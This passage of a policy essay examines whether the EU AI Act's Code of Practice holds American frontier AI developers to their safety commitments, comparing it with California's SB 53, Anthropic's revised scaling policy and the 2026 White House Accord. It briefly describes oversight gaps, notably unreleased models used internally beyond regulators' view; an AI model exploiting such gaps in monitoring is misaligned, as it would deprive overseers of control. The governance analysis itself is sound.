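- Its market is too large for companies to give up.
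- It has the capacity to write and enforce rules.
- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Making separate versions of a product for different markets costs too much.

The Code meets some of these conditions better than others. OpenAI counts EU countries among its top markets, and no developer can escape the Act by moving its headquarters. The EU's rules are stricter than US federal rules. Its regulatory capacity is more doubtful because the AI Office has few people to supervise the most advanced models.

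On the last condition, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that developers were unlikely to train different models for different jurisdictions just to avoid the Act, because training a model above the EU's threshold costs so much. If a developer tests a model for biological risks before selling it in Europe, Americans who use the same model benefit too.

But a company can meet many of the Code's requirements without changing the model, and can do so for Europe alone. OpenAI, for example, gave the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risks for EU purposes, which need not change anything in California. A company can also run a safety filter in one region but not another without retraining the model.

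Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in 2022, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, where companies change their products outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, where other governments adopt similar laws. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the proposed AI Act, and that a *de facto* effect was particularly likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. However, the draft they studied predated the Act's present duties for general-purpose models.

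Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more sceptical that year. He expected the Act to have a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect, partly because companies could adapt much of their software to local markets. His argument is weaker for a frontier model than for a hiring tool built for one country, but it applies well to the Code's reports and procedures.

Anchoring is also harder to show than the Brussels effect. A company that follows the Code worldwide might have done the same things anyway, because it feared lawsuits, wanted to reassure customers or believed the risks were real. The useful evidence is how a company acts when it has a reason to drop its commitments.

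### Most of the practices came first

The main practices are older than the Code. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates its Preparedness Framework to December 2023, and Anthropic published its own policy three months earlier. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks. That promise probably explains why Meta published one and xAI released a draft in February 2025, when neither had agreed to follow the Code.

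The months between January and August 2025 offer a rough test of whether legal duties were the main reason companies kept their safety frameworks. If they were, some companies might have dropped their frameworks in this period, after Trump had revoked the executive order and before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic updated theirs, while Meta and xAI released new ones. The test is rough because the companies knew the European duties were coming and may not have wanted to drop something they would soon need again.

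The Code may still have made existing practices more thorough. CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". It cited an assessment in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and noted that hardly any had defined how much risk they would accept. Companies that say they test for biological weapons can also differ in how thoroughly they do it, since one may ask a model some exam questions while another runs a long trial with human participants.

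Whether the Code has brought that improvement is mostly invisible from outside, because the full Model Reports go only to the AI Office.

### What OpenAI cut and then restored

The closest thing to a documented case of European law holding a company to an earlier commitment concerns persuasion. In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would handle such risks through other policies, such as its rules for users.

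A year later, harmful manipulation appeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Since the Code covers manipulation and California's law doesn't, European law is very probably why OpenAI restored a category it had cut.

This is a modest success, though, because OpenAI restored the persuasion category without setting capability levels for it. OpenAI had also chosen to remove the category, and that choice is only loosely linked to Washington. The revoked executive order had listed tests on using software "to influence real or virtual events" among the results to report, and those tests might have covered persuasion.

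No company is known to have stopped a safety test for Americans while continuing it for Europeans. Doing so would make little sense when both use the same model, because the test costs the same however many countries benefit from it. A company is more likely to treat Europe differently in its reporting, release dates or features.

### Signatories compared with Meta and xAI

If the Code were changing what companies do, the companies that signed all of it should behave differently from those that refused all or part of it. The table shows the other safety arrangements each company has joined.

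| Company | 2023 pledges | The Code | Federal testing agreement | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | In full | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | In full | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | In full | Not among the five | No |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | No | Safety chapter | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Not among the five | Yes |

Meta isn't among the five developers with federal testing agreements, and it had objected to the Code's rule on outside evaluators. That suggests it is generally reluctant to let others test its models before release. xAI also took the same position in Europe and the United States, accepting safety testing but resisting disclosure of its training data. The companies' existing preferences seem to explain which commitments they accepted, so even if full signatories turned out to be more careful, it would be hard to credit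 the Code.

The companies' conduct doesn't clearly correspond to how much of the code they signed, either. xAI broke its own safety policy soon after signing the safety chapter, but the best-known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the whole code. Signing therefore didn't keep dangerous models contained, though the incidents don't show that signatories are more reckless, because OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed them and may run more demanding tests.

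The full signatories also differ from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document for legal compliance, but TensorFeed, an AI news site, found none from Google DeepMind. There are too few companies for a comparison of this kind to isolate the effect of signing.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the hardest case for the view that European law has held companies to their commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with their dangers. Later versions still included a promise not to train or release models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

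The promise had an exception for cases where a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the danger, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026, about seven months after the company agreed to sign the Code. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that a careful developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. The new version also committed Anthropic to publishing regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of planned safety work.

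| | Anthropic's pledge before February 2026 | Anthropic's policy since then | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must hold back | Its safeguards can't keep the risk acceptable | As before, but only with a significant lead over competitors | It judges the risk unacceptable under its own framework |
| Whether competitors matter | As an exception | Yes, in the main rule | Only exceptionally, according to the AI Office |
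| Whether training must stop | Yes | Only if the conditions for a pause are met | Yes on paper, but the full assessment is due only before release |
| Who can enforce it | Anthropic | Anthropic | The Commission, but only through the AI Act |

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its safeguards aren't ready, and a competitor is weeks from releasing a similar model. Anthropic should have stopped under the old pledge, unless it used the exception, but it could continue under the new policy because it has no significant lead.

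The Code would make it difficult to sell that model in Europe. Anthropic would have to judge the risk acceptable under the framework it gives the AI Office. It could rewrite the framework to allow the release, but it would have to log and explain the change and send the office the new version within five business days. The office has reportedly said that pointing to a competitor isn't enough to justify a riskier release. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's sale under the AI Act.

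The Code would do less to stop the training. Under its text, as copied by the Future of Life Institute, signatories will proceed with "development" only if the risks are acceptable. However, during training it requires only lighter tests at points the company chooses, unless the results call for more. The specific responses it lists are to withhold or withdraw the model, add protections and assess it again, but not to stop a training run. Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act applies to a model before it reaches the market, so a promise about training would be especially hard to enforce.

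The Code would probably have preserved a limit on what Anthropic can sell in Europe, but not its promise to stop building more powerful models. The Code didn't stop Anthropic from removing that promise from its public policy, and the AI Office isn't known to have objected. Anthropic may have kept a stricter rule in the framework it gives the office, but outsiders can't check this because the unredacted framework is confidential.

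Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of competition. Washington hadn't dropped this commitment, since neither the White House pledges nor the executive order contained it. But the lack of federal limits on Anthropic's American competitors was part of the competitive pressure, and a rule that bound them all would have removed some of it.

OpenAI has a similar escape clause. In its April 2025 framework, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". It had signed the Code more than a year earlier, so it evidently didn't think the Code had settled that question.

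### State laws as a rival explanation

California's SB 53 is another reason companies follow many of the practices in the Code. The law, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company.

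Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect. The timing suggests that it was responding to that law rather than to the EU's rules, since the Commission's enforcement powers would not begin for more than seven months. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 followed both sets of rules, and CIO Dive describes its protocols as addressing risks "as defined under California's AI act". Only the parts of these frameworks with no equivalent in California's law can clearly be attributed to European rules.

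European law may have influenced California's. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers that had signed the Code as complying with the state's requirements, so the Code was at least part of the debate. But SB 53 doesn't include that arrangement, and it grew out of the vetoed SB 1047, which legislators introduced months before drafting of the Code began.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are too recent to explain what companies did in 2025. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Such laws could matter more in future, because a developer that has to comply with several states' laws may find it simplest to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

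Congress can override state laws but not the AI Act. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If SB 53 were overridden or struck down and companies kept their frameworks, the case that European law holds them to their commitments would be much stronger. While both laws are in force, it's difficult to tell which one leads companies to keep their frameworks.

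### The 2026 incidents and the White House Accord

The incidents of 2026 gave companies and Washington reasons to act that had nothing to do with Europe. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that Trump's June order was a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. American law may therefore already offer a way to hold a company to a safety policy that it advertises and then ignores.

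On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
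- outside auditors
- an independent board committee that reviews the audits and sees that problems get fixed

The Accord's signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

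The Accord came too late to explain anything companies did in the Code's first year. Meta refused the European commitments but accepted partly similar American ones in the Accord. It also explicitly covers training, where European law is weakest. If the companies keep these promises, some of the practices people now credit to the EU will also have an American explanation.

### How the anchor could fail

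None of the large American signatories had left the Code by September 2026. The AI Act would still apply to a company that left, so withdrawal would weaken the European constraint on that company but not remove it.

Companies have withheld models from Europe before, though usually over other laws. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months later than in most of the world, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. Meta also restricted Llama 4's multimodal models there. If a developer kept a model out of the EU altogether, Americans could use a version that had never gone through the European process.

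So far this has mostly meant delays and missing features, since a company that stayed away permanently would lose too much business. Restricted releases could become a bigger problem. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners and later added another 150 organisations, Fortune reported. It limited access because the model was dangerous, not to avoid the Act. Even so, large companies were using a powerful model while the AI Office was still asking for access.

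The EU could weaken the rules itself, under trade pressure from Washington or pressure from companies such as Meta. The AI Omnibus did not change the main duties and dates for general-purpose models, which is fairly good evidence that the pressure hadn't worked by the summer of 2026. The review of the Code due by 2027 will be another opportunity to weaken it.

The Commission could also keep the law as it is and enforce it gently to avoid a trade dispute. That would be much harder to detect. Four months without a fine is normal for a new regulator, but two or three years without one would start to look deliberate.

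The failure of European law with the most evidence behind it concerns models that stay inside the company. A developer can use an unreleased model for months to write code or help train its successor. The Code refers to a model's "use" as well as its sale, but the full assessment and the Model Report are due only when the model goes on the market. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during testing, and whether the Act covered them is still in dispute.

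The revoked executive order was stronger on this point because it required reports on "ongoing or planned" training whether or not the company meant to sell the model. European law replaces some of that reporting. Providers must notify the Commission of systemic-risk models early, and each Model Report describes the company's plans for the next six months. But a company that never offers a model in Europe may not have to tell the Commission anything about it. California's law covers catastrophic risks from internal use more directly and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments.
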